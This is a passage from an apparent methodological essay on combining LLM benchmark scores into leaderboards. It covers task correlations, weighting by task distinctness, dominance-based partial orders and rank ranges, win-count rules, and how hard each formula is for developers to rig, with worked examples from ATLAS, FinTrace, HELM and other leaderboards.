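The correlation between two tasks across a whole leaderboard can differ sharply from their correlation among its best models. In the invented table, maths and science have a correlation of +0.26 across all five models, but −0.66 without E, which is weak at both. Someone choosing among the other four would be wrong to treat these tasks as interchangeable.

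Sha and Zhao found the same kind of reversal between MATH, a set of maths problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 better-known ones. Much of the difference came from the mix of model sizes. The correlation within the subset stayed negative after they controlled for size, so how developers trained or selected these models may also have contributed.

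Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by average score and calculated the effective dimension in overlapping groups of 500 models. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. Sorting can weaken correlations by itself, because among models with the same average, one that scores higher on one task must score lower on another. But this effect also applies to the upper-middle group, where the effective dimension was lowest. They suggest that the leading models differ more because their developers concentrated on different skills.

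An analyst should check for overlap between tasks using the models that readers will choose between. By this check, BBH and MMLU-Pro are near-substitutes, since their correlation was at least 0.88 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao examined, but the pair MATH and MuSR are not.

### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt reported a trade-off between the diversity of a suite's tasks and the stability of its ranking. They measured diversity on a scale from 0, when every task gives the same ranking, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated.

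For seven suites that average scores, they measured instability by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the expected gaps between models on the task without changing their order, just as reducing the task's weight would. They searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that most changed the overall ranking, and could randomise at least 99% of a task's answers. For 11 suites that use win rates, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that group.

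More diverse suites were less stable. Zhang and Hardt measured instability by the share of pairs of models that changed order. This share had a correlation with diversity of 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. Noise could reverse 54% of pairs in an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, but only 12% in SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks with a diversity of 0.13.

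They also included two artificial suites. One had random scores and was the most diverse, and the other was a single task copied 100 times, which made it perfectly stable. The real suites offered no better combination of diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes. A leaderboard operator can make a ranking as stable as they like by adding copies of a task, so stability alone is not a sign of quality.

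Part of this trade-off follows from arithmetic. If every task ranks two models in the same order, changing the task weights cannot reverse them, so a suite whose tasks agree has to be stable. The size of the effect also depends on how much noise the test allows. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, noise could reverse only 13% of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, although one model could still move by 45% of the ranking's length.

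Later work suggests that some of the diversity comes from differences in how well models were prepared for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The rankings then agreed closely across benchmarks, and a single number per model accounted for almost all of the score table. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no training data. Model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed at first but became much more alike after the models adapted to each task.

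If unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, giving every model the same preparation can produce a stable ranking even when the suite covers many skills. Such a ranking suits a developer who plans to train a model further and wants to know its potential. It is less useful to a customer who will use the model as released, because any lack of preparation will make it perform worse for them.

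### Grouping tasks into families

One fix is to apply symmetry to task families, such as coding or maths, instead of to individual tasks. The analyst averages the scores within each family and runs the tests on the averages. If a family consists of two identical maths columns, averaging them restores the original table exactly.

It assumes that the families are right and deserve equal treatment, and that the average is a fair summary of each family. Correlation is a poor guide to the first of these. In the invented table, coding and science have a correlation of 0.97, so an analyst might merge them. That raises the weight of maths from a quarter to a third and has much the same effect as copying it:

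| Tasks used for the Lorenz test | A and B | C and D | D and E | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | open | open | D | 8 |
| Maths copied | B | C | D | 10 |
| Coding and science merged | B | C | open | 9 |
| Maths and science merged | open | open | D | 8 |

Without E, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.72. A customer who needs both a programmer and a science tutor would also have good reason to keep the two tasks separate, even if they were perfectly correlated in today's models. Families should therefore reflect what people want from a model, with correlations used to check for groupings the analyst has missed.

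A benchmark's official categories need the same check. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, formed only seven groups. Its tests of simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript measured almost the same skill. Treating each category as a separate family would count that skill three times.

### Weighting tasks by how distinct they are

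Weights can also reflect how much tasks overlap, without dividing them into distinct families. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* bases the weights on the distance between each pair of tasks, which the analyst has to supply. The paper shows that the weights can change abruptly under the obvious rule, which is to have a group of near-copies share the weight of one task.

With one coding test and three almost identical maths tests, coding gets half of the weight and the maths tests share the other half. If two of the maths tests are much closer to each other than to the third, those two share a quarter of the total weight and the third gets a quarter. If all three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. Because the maths tests are nearly identical, a tiny change in the distances between them is enough to switch between these cases, which would make the third test's weight jump between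 a quarter and a sixth.

The paper therefore replaces the rule with a weaker one, under which adding a near-copy should change only the weights of tasks close to it. Its four other axioms require that every task has some weight, tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights, near-copies have nearly equal weights, and small changes to the tasks change the weights only slightly.

Lin and Lin use a simpler formula based on the benchmarks' written descriptions. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance dᵢⱼ measures how different two descriptions are. Benchmark i then gets a weight proportional to

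1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/(2h²)),

where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so a benchmark unlike any other has a sum of about 1, and one with an exact copy has a sum of about 2 and half the weight.

To test this, they added four copies of one benchmark at a time to a table of 148 benchmarks and 354 versions of models. The models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights, though one model still moved 44 places with the new weights. The new weights made the ranking less sensitive to duplication but did not significantly change how well it predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit.

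Missing scores can undo that benefit. With four copies, the original and each copy get a fifth of the weight intended for the skill they test, so the skill gets only that fifth for a model scored only on the original. When each copy had scores for only a quarter of the models scored on the original, the new weights moved models by 0.76 places on average, more than the 0.68 under equal weights. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it had scores on reduced this to 0.15.

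All such weights assume that an unusual task deserves more influence. But a task may look unusual because its scores are noisy. Navasardyan and Davtyan make this point about the benchmarks in their audit that were hardest to predict from the others. Computing distances from descriptions avoids rewarding noise directly, but tasks with similar content can still produce different rankings, as the cybersecurity tasks show.

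### Removing overlapping tasks

Removing a duplicated task is the easiest fix to explain, and it sometimes changes the ranking very little. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Portuguese text, has 22 tasks, several of which reuse the same source material. Dropping four of the overlapping tasks gave a ranking of 93 models with a Kendall tau of 0.97 against the original, and seven of the top ten stayed the same.

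Removing a task is justified only if the remaining task can replace it. An exact copy can, but a separate test of the same skill may reduce random error or distinguish models for which the other test is too easy or too hard. Lin and Lin found that using all the available benchmarks instead of ten selected ones raised the average rank correlation with benchmarks left out of the fit from 0.804 to 0.839. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the questions before.

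Under dominance, removing a task cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, because it only removes a condition. Removing a task can therefore raise p even if the task measures something unique, so a higher p is not evidence that the task was redundant.

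## What happens when real leaderboards are re-scored

Complete score tables for recent models are rare, but *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one for 26 language models. ATLAS measures how well a model handles very long inputs, using nine benchmarks grouped into three categories. The foundational category covers finding, combining and reasoning about facts in a long text. The application category covers question answering, learning from examples, code, and memory of past conversations. The holistic category is two sets of realistic questions about long documents. The foundational and application scores are averages over inputs of about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

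### The test on six models

The published ranking uses the harmonic mean of the three category scores. These are its six highest-ranked models, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer ones since:

| Model | Foundational | Application | Holistic | Arithmetic | Geometric | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.36 | 74.98 | 73.37 | 78.24 | 78.03 | 73.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.96 | 72.86 | 71.72 | 77.85 | 77.47 | 71.72 |
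| GPT-5.5 | 89.41 | 65.72 | 72.49 | 75.87 | 75.24 | 65.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.00 | 64.26 | 72.59 | 74.95 | 74.32 | 64.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.03 | 66.09 | 70.96 | 74.36 | 73.89 | 66.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.40 | 68.80 | 70.69 | 73.30 | 73.13 | 68.80 |

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank the six models in this order, so Kendall's tau between any two of them is 1. Ranking the models by their worst category score moves Gemini 3 Pro from sixth to third and GPT-5.2 from fourth to sixth. It reverses five of the 15 pairs of models, so its tau with each of the three means is 0.33. An analyst who tried only the three means would wrongly conclude that the choice of formula makes no difference.

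Applying the three tests to these scores gives:

| Axioms | Comparable pairs | p | Bound on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 4 of 15 | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Monotonicity and symmetry | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Monotonicity, symmetry and preference for balance | 10 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last bound is exact because the arithmetic mean and the worst-category score order all five open pairs differently. Every score that satisfies all three axioms ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, so the five open pairs are all among the other four models.

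First place can also change if the aggregate score doesn't have to favor balanced performance. Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro in a weighted mean once the weight on the foundational category rises from 33% to just over 42% and the other two weights shrink equally. This is a fairly modest change (r* = 0.13). The rankings by foundational score alone and by application score alone disagree on the order of nine pairs of models, which gives a τ of −0.2.

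Some pairs are open only because of tiny differences. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 by more than a point in two categories but trails by 0.10 in the third, so neither dominates the other. Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval for every score. If the two models' errors are independent, the interval for that 0.10-point difference extends about five points on either side.

Joint intervals for all 45 differences (15 pairs in three categories) show that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are incomparable, but leave the other 14 pairs undecided. The main obstacle is the holistic category, where the six models' scores span only 2.7 points. With 603 questions, that range is too small to establish a clear lead for any model.

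### The whole table and its top

The same tests give much better bounds for all 26 models:

| Axioms | Top ten: comparable pairs | Top ten: bound | All 26: comparable pairs | All 26: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 16 of 45 | −0.29 | 237 of 325 | 0.46 |
| Monotonicity and symmetry | 17 of 45 | −0.24 | 262 of 325 | 0.61 |
| All three | 26 of 45 | 0.16 | 289 of 325 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement comes from a gap in the middle of the ranking, between the 17th model, with a published score of 60.1, and the 18th, with 49.5. Dominance decides 149 of the 153 pairs with one model on each side of this gap, compared with 78 of the 136 pairs within the top 17. The weaker models raise p here, as model E did in the invented table.

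They raise Kendall's tau too. Over all 26 models, the rankings by arithmetic mean and by worst category have a τ of 0.785, with one tie broken to match the partial order. They disagree on one pair fewer than the lower bound of 0.778 allows. Among the top ten models, τ is only 0.2.

Huang and colleagues compared the harmonic mean with three alternatives on the full table:

| Alternative to the harmonic mean | τ | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
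|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.988 | 2 | 2 places |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.975 | 4 | 3 places |
| Worst category | 0.809 | 31 | 7 places |

They conclude that the formula is not a critical choice, which is fair when models are ranked by a mean but not when they are ranked by their worst category. Claude Opus 4.5 rises seven places, from tenth to third, because its three scores all lie between 69 and 71 and it has no weak category. GPT-5.2 falls from fourth to tenth because of its application score of 64.26.

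Rankings also depend on the choice of input lengths, which comes before any averaging across categories. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, 20 of the 26 models changed place and seven moved at least two places. Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. Their formula weights each stretch of the range by its width in tokens, so the stretch from 512,000 tokens to a million carries about half of the weight in the first two categories. Extending the range adds new scores as well as changing the weights, so this is not purely a change of formula, though readers see a single headline number either way.

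### How different the alternatives are

In 2022, Pierre Colombo and colleagues re-scored language benchmarks by combining task rankings with a rule based on the Borda count, and reached different conclusions about the leading systems than the mean would give. The same year, Mark Rofin and colleagues proposed *Vote'n'Rank*, a set of voting rules for benchmarks with several tasks. More recent studies vary widely in how far their alternatives depart from the original formula, which explains much of the difference in their results.

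In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on financial questions that require looking up data with software tools. They scored each model on nine metrics, such as choosing the right tools, avoiding wasted steps and giving a correct final answer, and ranked the models by the mean. They then re-ranked the models after leaving out each metric in turn, giving groups of metrics equal weight, or replacing the mean with the median. The lowest τ with the published ranking was 0.974, meaning one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. The top three models were always the same.

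Most of these alternatives are very similar to the original. Leaving out one of the nine metrics raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. The pair that changed order under the equal-weight and median versions, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, have nearly equal published scores (0.585 and 0.589).

Ranking models by their worst metric, which Cao and colleagues did not try, reverses seven pairs in their published scores (τ = 0.82) and changes the winner. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest mean score, but its lowest score is 0.53, for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 has no score below 0.578 and moves from third to first.

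The value of 0.82 is not a lower limit either. Dominance decides only 25 of the 78 pairs in the FinTrace table, so the lower bound on τ under monotonicity alone is −0.36. Ranking by step efficiency alone, which is a weighted mean with all the weight on one metric, gives a τ of −0.05 with the published order. The τ of 0.974 therefore applies only to the formulas that Cao and colleagues tried.

The largest changes in any of these studies come from scoring each model by its weakest task. Gilda and Gilda compared this rule with the mean on two HELM leaderboards. They report the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the models' positions in two rankings and is usually higher than Kendall's tau. In ATLAS, for example, the rankings by worst category and by harmonic mean had a Spearman correlation of 0.945 and a tau of 0.809.

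| Leaderboard | Models | Tasks | Spearman correlation | Largest move | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 22 | 5 | 0.87 | 8 places | 4 |
| HELM Lite | 54 | 10 | 0.89 | 21 places | 0 |

HELM Lite has the higher correlation even though its two top fives have no model in common, because the correlation covers all 54 models.

On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The mean had hidden this real weakness. The result on HELM Lite is harder to interpret. The weakest task there is typically a translation test, so the weakest-task ranking is probably close to a ranking by translation alone. The test is scored by BLEU, which measures how much of a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Even leading models score only about 0.26, partly because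 a good translation can use different words. A BLEU score of 0.26 is not meaningfully worse than an accuracy of 0.5, so taking the lower of the two is not very informative.

### Rules that count wins

Some leaderboards start from head-to-head results, and the usual ways of combining these can be nearly equivalent. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) asked seven models to build interactive data dashboards and had an AI judge compare the dashboards in pairs, with human-made dashboards as an eighth contestant. A Bradley–Terry model, a Thurstone–Mosteller model and the average win rate all ranked the eight contestants in the same order.

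This agreement is much less surprising than it looks. A Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a strength θ and assumes that i beats j with probability

σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the best fit, each contestant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all contestants meet equally often, a higher θ always means more predicted wins, so ranking by θ has to give the same order as ranking by wins. Eight contestants form 28 pairs, and 120 tasks allow 3,360 comparisons. Wang and Deng had usable results for 3,325 of them, so their tournament was almost perfectly balanced. The Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with a very similar curve based on the normal distribution. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, adds that ranking by average place gives the same order as the average win rate, even with ties.

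Other choices in DashArena did change the order. Giving each topic equal weight swapped DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using a different AI judge on a sample of the comparisons reversed two of the 28 pairs, for a τ of 0.857. The win counts also leave out information that another formula might use, such as how often each model's dashboards loaded properly. Grok 4.3 came last in the judge's preferences but second on this measure, with 84.2% to GPT-5.5's 85.8%.

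Rules based on wins can differ more when the matches are unevenly distributed. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, ranked 39 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 147,015 matches in ten games. Their scheduling system gives more matches to closely matched models, and some games have far more matches than others. The main ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model in which every game has equal weight. They compared it with six other rules:

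| Alternative rule | Pairs reversed (of 741) | τ | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, every match counts equally | 20 | 0.946 | 5 places |
| Bradley–Terry, every pair of models counts equally | 22 | 0.941 | 4 places |
| Mean of predicted win probabilities in each game | 22 | 0.941 | 3 places |
| Mean place in each game | 23 | 0.938 | 4 places |
| Bradley–Terry, every category of game counts equally | 30 | 0.919 | 4 places |
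| Mean of actual win rates in each game | 31 | 0.916 | 4 places |

The rule with the highest τ also moves a single model the furthest. Counting every match equally raises the combined weight of poker and bargaining from 20% to 40%, because they have the most matches.

The top of this ranking is unusually secure, at least under these seven rules. Six of them, including the original, put the same four models in the top four places. The seventh, which weights each category equally, moves GPT-5.5 up to fourth and GPT-6 Astra down to fifth. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 63 Elo points, so a moderate change of weights is unlikely to move it out of first place.

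The middle of the ranking is much more crowded. From 14th to 24th place, neighbouring models are at most nine points apart. When Plomecka and colleagues resampled the matches to estimate sampling error, they could separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours. Each of the six rules reverses fewer pairs than the 48 left unresolved, so many of the reversals may be between models whose order was already uncertain.

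None of the six rules tests a strong preference for one kind of game. Claude Opus 5 ranks eighth overall and GPT-5.6 Sol 13th, but their results in individual games point in different directions:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 6th | 27th |
| Four in a Row | 6th | 23rd |
| Chess | 26th | 13th |
| Bargaining | 30th | 12th |

Neither model dominates the other, so a monotonic score can put either one first. Someone choosing a model for negotiation would have good reason to reverse the published order. How closely a rule agrees with the published ranking is separate from how easily a developer can game it. Gordienko and colleagues found that the mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate of the rules they compared.

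### How far the tasks agree

The open pairs in FinTrace come largely from two of its nine metrics, step efficiency and the redundancy score, which reward a model for reaching an answer without unnecessary or repeated tool calls. Qwen-3.5-9B, the lowest-ranked model, scores a perfect 1.000 on both because it makes very few calls, but it scores only 0.109 for choosing the right tools. No other model matches its efficiency, so none dominates it. For the same reason, no higher-ranked model dominates Llama 3.3 70B or OSS-120B, the next two from the bottom.

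Removing the two efficiency metrics raises the number of comparable pairs from 25 to 56 of 78, and the bound from −0.36 to 0.44. The better reason to leave them out is that they break the monotonicity axiom, because fewer steps are an improvement only if the model still does the work. Cao and colleagues describe the weak models' behaviour as degenerate. An analyst could keep efficiency in the table by measuring it only on questions the model answered correctly.

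Exploiting these metrics takes extreme weights. When the other eight metrics are weighted equally, Qwen-3.5-9B overtakes Claude Opus 4.6 only if step efficiency has more than 85% of the total weight. This is why every moderate re-weighting that Cao and colleagues tried left the top three unchanged, even though the bound is negative. The seven other metrics mostly rank the leading models similarly, and Claude Opus 4.6 matches or beats every model except GPT-5.4 on all seven.

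In ATLAS, averaging task scores into categories hides much of the disagreement between tasks. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between code and retrieval (finding facts in a long text) is only 0.07, and between code and reasoning it is 0.17. Code is one of four scores in the application category, while retrieval and reasoning are two of the three in the foundational category. The test starts from the category averages, so the bounds of 0.46 to 0.78 cover only formulas that combine the three category scores. A formula that gave code its own weight could produce a ranking outside those bounds.

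## Reporting the result and choosing a model

A publisher who runs the test on a leaderboard should report the axioms, the comparable share p, the bound on Kendall tau, a diagram of the partial order and a rank range for each model. The axioms come first because everything else depends on them. The share and the bound describe the whole table, but a reader interested in one model needs its rank range, which runs from the best to the worst place that an admissible score can give the model.

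### Working out the range

Suppose the partial order on n models puts a models above X and b models below it. Every admissible score then ranks X behind those a models and ahead of those b models, so X can rank no higher than a + 1 and no lower than n − b.

X can reach both ends of this range. It takes the best place when the a models above it come first, then X, then all the others, with each group in an order that agrees with the partial order. This is a linear extension, because any model above one of the a models is also above X and so is in the first group. X takes the worst place when the b models below it come last, with X just before them. Under each of the three sets of axioms below, every linear extension is the ranking given by some admissible score, so the range is exact.

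| Model | Monotonicity | Monotonicity and symmetry | Monotonicity, symmetry and preference for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| D | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the analyst allows only weighted means, the formula's limits still hold but can be too wide. For example, no weighted mean ranks A fourth, because no set of weights puts both C and D above it.

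The number of places between a model's best and worst rank equals the number of models it is incomparable with. The average over all models is therefore (1 − p)(n − 1), which is 2.8 places for the invented table under dominance. Individual ranges can be much wider or narrower than the average, as they are for the six highest-ranked models in ATLAS, the long-text benchmark:

| Model | Published rank | Range under monotonicity | Range under all three axioms |
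|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

Besides the two models whose places are fixed under all three axioms, only GPT-5.5 is certain to avoid sixth place.

### Ranges that allow for sampling error

In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for a different kind of uncertainty. They ran ten open models 20 times on each benchmark and drew an arrow from one model to another only when the results established that the first had the higher expected score. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, three models in the middle had no arrows between them. Four models were above them and three below, so each of the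 three has a range of 5 to 7.

In nine of the 20 runs, that run's ranking differed from the ranking based on all 20, and every reversal was among three closely matched models. A conventional ranking would have given those three models separate places. The method keeps the chance of ever drawing a false arrow at or below 5%, even if someone checks the diagram after every run. This guarantee covers repeated runs on the same questions, not performance on new ones.

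A missing arrow in their diagram means the pair is undecided for lack of data, not incomparable, so more runs might settle it. A diagram that includes both kinds of pair should mark them differently, for instance with a dotted line for undecided pairs.

The rank ranges can cover both kinds of uncertainty if the analyst counts only the comparisons that joint confidence intervals support. With 500 questions per task, the intervals support only one dominance comparison in the invented table, C above E. C's rank then ranges from 1 to 4 and E's from 2 to 5, and the other three models could have any rank.

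### Partial orders in published research

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* compares algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems, using two criteria: the lowest error an algorithm reaches in a fixed time and the time it takes to reach a given error. It builds a separate partial order for each problem by dominance, then measures how typical each order is instead of merging them.

The measure, called depth, compares an order with groups of the observed orders. A group encloses an order if the order includes every comparison shared by the whole group and only comparisons found in at least one of its members. Depth is the weighted share of suitable groups that enclose the order. The most typical order had a depth of 0.65 and ranked all three algorithms. The least typical order, at 0.29, came from a model trained on *War and Peace*. That order put plain gradient descent ahead of Adam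 and momentum, two methods designed to improve on it.

A second comparison covered 11 optimisers, with running times in six versions of each test problem as the criteria. The three most typical orders all placed random search last and a method called PSO tenth, with two others sharing eighth and ninth place. The order common to all three has a p of 0.6, but it leaves the best seven optimisers incomparable, each with a range of 1 to 7, so it can't be used to choose among them. Earlier researchers had published a complete ranking from the same data, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that such a ranking is reasonable.

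Partial orders can also expose exaggerated claims. The developers of an algorithm called DVC had reported that it was slightly worse than one rival on two of 13 problems and better on the other 11. On the most typical problem, however, DVC was incomparable with another rival, DSSP, so DSSP must have beaten it on at least one of the four measures, and the developers' own tables confirmed that it had.

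In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) applied depth to language models. They compared 354 combinations of a model and a rule for choosing each next word, using the coherence, diversity and predictability of the text. They ranked all the combinations with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to how often one dominated another. But across 1,314 prompts, the most typical order of the four best combinations, with a depth of 0.977, placed none above another. The complete ranking had therefore separated four combinations that usually had different strengths.

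They advise deciding in advance whether the purpose requires every method to have a place in the ranking. Depth also has a practical drawback. Its computing time grows exponentially in the worst case, so they applied it to only four combinations.

### When a buyer has to pick one model

A partial order may leave several models at the top, but it still gives a buyer who needs one model a shortlist. The winner under any strictly monotonic score is a model that no other model dominates, so the buyer can discard the dominated models before choosing a formula. In the invented table, dominance leaves A, B, C and D on the shortlist, and preference for balance leaves A and B.

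The buyer can then apply weights that match the intended use. Someone who gives maths 40% of the weight and the other tasks 20% each would choose B, by 75.2 to 73.4. A buyer without clear weights can test the shortlisted models on a sample of real requests.

Some buyers can use more than one model. Sending each request to the better of A and B would give an average of 79.75, compared with 76.75 for A alone. Adding C and D would raise it only to 81. These buyers should start from the dominance shortlist, which keeps specialists such as D.

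The top few models in a single ranking can be a poor choice of models to combine. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues imagine six models, a to f. Sixty per cent of users prefer them in alphabetical order and the rest in reverse order. A Bradley–Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top, although these are the three models that 40% of users like least. The researchers also construct a second population with the same head-to-head results, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. A ranking formula based only on head-to-head results therefore cannot distinguish the two populations.

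They therefore design a ranking that limits the share of users who would prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. Ideally, the limit would be 1/k. Their proof for choosing a single group of k models guarantees only about 16/k, which exceeds 1 for a top ten and so sets no limit. The method did much better in experiments with data from LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

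Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, look for a small portfolio of models that together suit most users. A simple way to build one is to repeatedly add the model that satisfies the most users not yet satisfied. Using about 89,000 votes from the same site, now called Arena, they found six models that covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. They treat each vote as a separate user, so the number of people who would benefit is uncertain.

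### When the order decides very little

Under dominance, a large suite may leave almost every model with a range of possible ranks from first to last. This is still useful because it shows that the published order comes largely from the formula. A publisher can add a preference for balance or restrict the weights, as long as readers can see which choice produced the extra comparisons. If the ranges remain very wide, readers will learn more from the task scores.

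A related objection is that dominance tends to rank fewer pairs of models as tasks are added. If X dominates Y on the longer list, X scores at least as high as Y on every earlier task, so either X already dominated Y or the two tied on all of them. A new task can therefore create dominance only between models that tied on every earlier task, but it can easily end existing dominance. If the invented table gained a fifth task on which E beat A, B and C, none of the three would still dominate E.

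This is the right result if some readers care about the new task, since they now have a reason to prefer E. But it also means publishers shouldn't compare p between suites with different numbers of tasks. The rule holds only for dominance. Under the generalised Lorenz order, adding a second maths test raised the number of comparable pairs from eight to ten.

Developers could exploit the dominance criterion by making a model the best at one minor task. If E's reading score rose from 94 to 98.5, no model would dominate it, p would fall from 0.3 to 0, and E's range of ranks would widen from 4–5 to 1–5. Its developer could then truthfully advertise that no other model beats it on every task.

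But E would not rank above any other model either. It would have the highest weighted mean only if reading had more than 97% of the weight and the other tasks shared the rest equally. It would still be last in the generalised Lorenz order. This tactic is easy to spot when the published results include the task that prevents each pair of models from being ranked and the change in weights needed to reverse their order in the weighted mean.

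### Choosing a formula for a single ranking

Some publishers need one ranking anyway, for a prize or a headline. They can print each model's range of ranks beside its place, such as "A: first (1 to 2)". Any strictly monotonic formula will rank a dominant model above the one it dominates, so the choice of formula matters only for pairs in which neither model dominates the other.

When the publisher knows what users want, their weights are the best basis. A publisher who also hopes to influence developers may have reason to adjust them. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a laboratory that works harder on tasks with more weight. For a single task, let w be the value of better performance to society, x the improvement produced by each unit of weight, s the variance of the score and r the laboratory's aversion to risk. A weight of v then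 produces a benefit of wxv, an effort cost of xv²/2 and a risk cost of rsv²/2. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives

xw − xv − rsv = 0, so v = xw / (x + rs).

If w and x are both 1, a task with rs = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91 and a noisier task with rs = 1 gets 0.5. The best weights for steering developers can therefore differ from the best weights for choosing a model today, because only the value to the user matters in that choice.

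The value w is a moral or political choice that can't be derived mathematically. Haupt and colleagues based their w on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Maths benchmarks did badly by this standard, but the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, scientists and safety, among other things.

Without agreed weights, a publisher could choose the formula that gives the most consistent ranking. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose this procedure for combining evaluators' rankings:

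1. Divide the evaluators at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate formula to both groups and count the pairs that it orders differently, with a tie counting as half a disagreement.
3. Repeat the division many times and choose the formula with the lowest average.

Counting ties prevents a formula that ranks all items equally from being selected. Candidate formulas must also satisfy basic axioms, because a formula that always lists the items alphabetically would be perfectly consistent while ignoring their scores.

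On a leaderboard, tasks would take the place of evaluators. The four invented tasks can be split into two halves of two tasks each in three ways. On average across these splits, the two halves order 3.67 of the ten pairs of models differently under the harmonic mean, 3.83 under the arithmetic mean and 4 under the geometric mean. These differences are too small to justify choosing one mean over another.

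The method carries over imperfectly from peer review, because two groups of reviewers judging the same papers should ideally agree, while models may rank differently on coding and maths for good reason. Splitting the questions within each task avoids this problem, but then the test measures only sampling error. Duplicated tasks can also make the formula look more consistent than it is if the copies land in different groups.

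### Resistance to training on the benchmark

A publisher may instead want a formula that is hard to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues took each model in turn and found the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The table gives the median number of tasks over all the models in each suite:

| Formula | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) |
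|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

The arithmetic mean is easier to game than the mean win rate because a developer can concentrate on the tasks with the most room for improvement. In the invented table, model C trails A by 34 points in total, so raising its maths score from 50 to 100 would more than close the gap. Under the mean win rate, C can gain at most one win per rival on each task. A perfect maths score would therefore give it 10 wins to A's 12, and its developer would have to train it on coding as well to catch A.

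The study makes gaming easy by design, assuming that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100%, leaves its other scores unchanged and has no effect on rivals. Real training on leaked questions may help less and may damage other skills. Many of the 4,507 models are near-copies from the same developers. However, keeping only the best model from each of the 718 accounts lowered the median for the mean win rate only from 22 to 21 and left the other medians unchanged.

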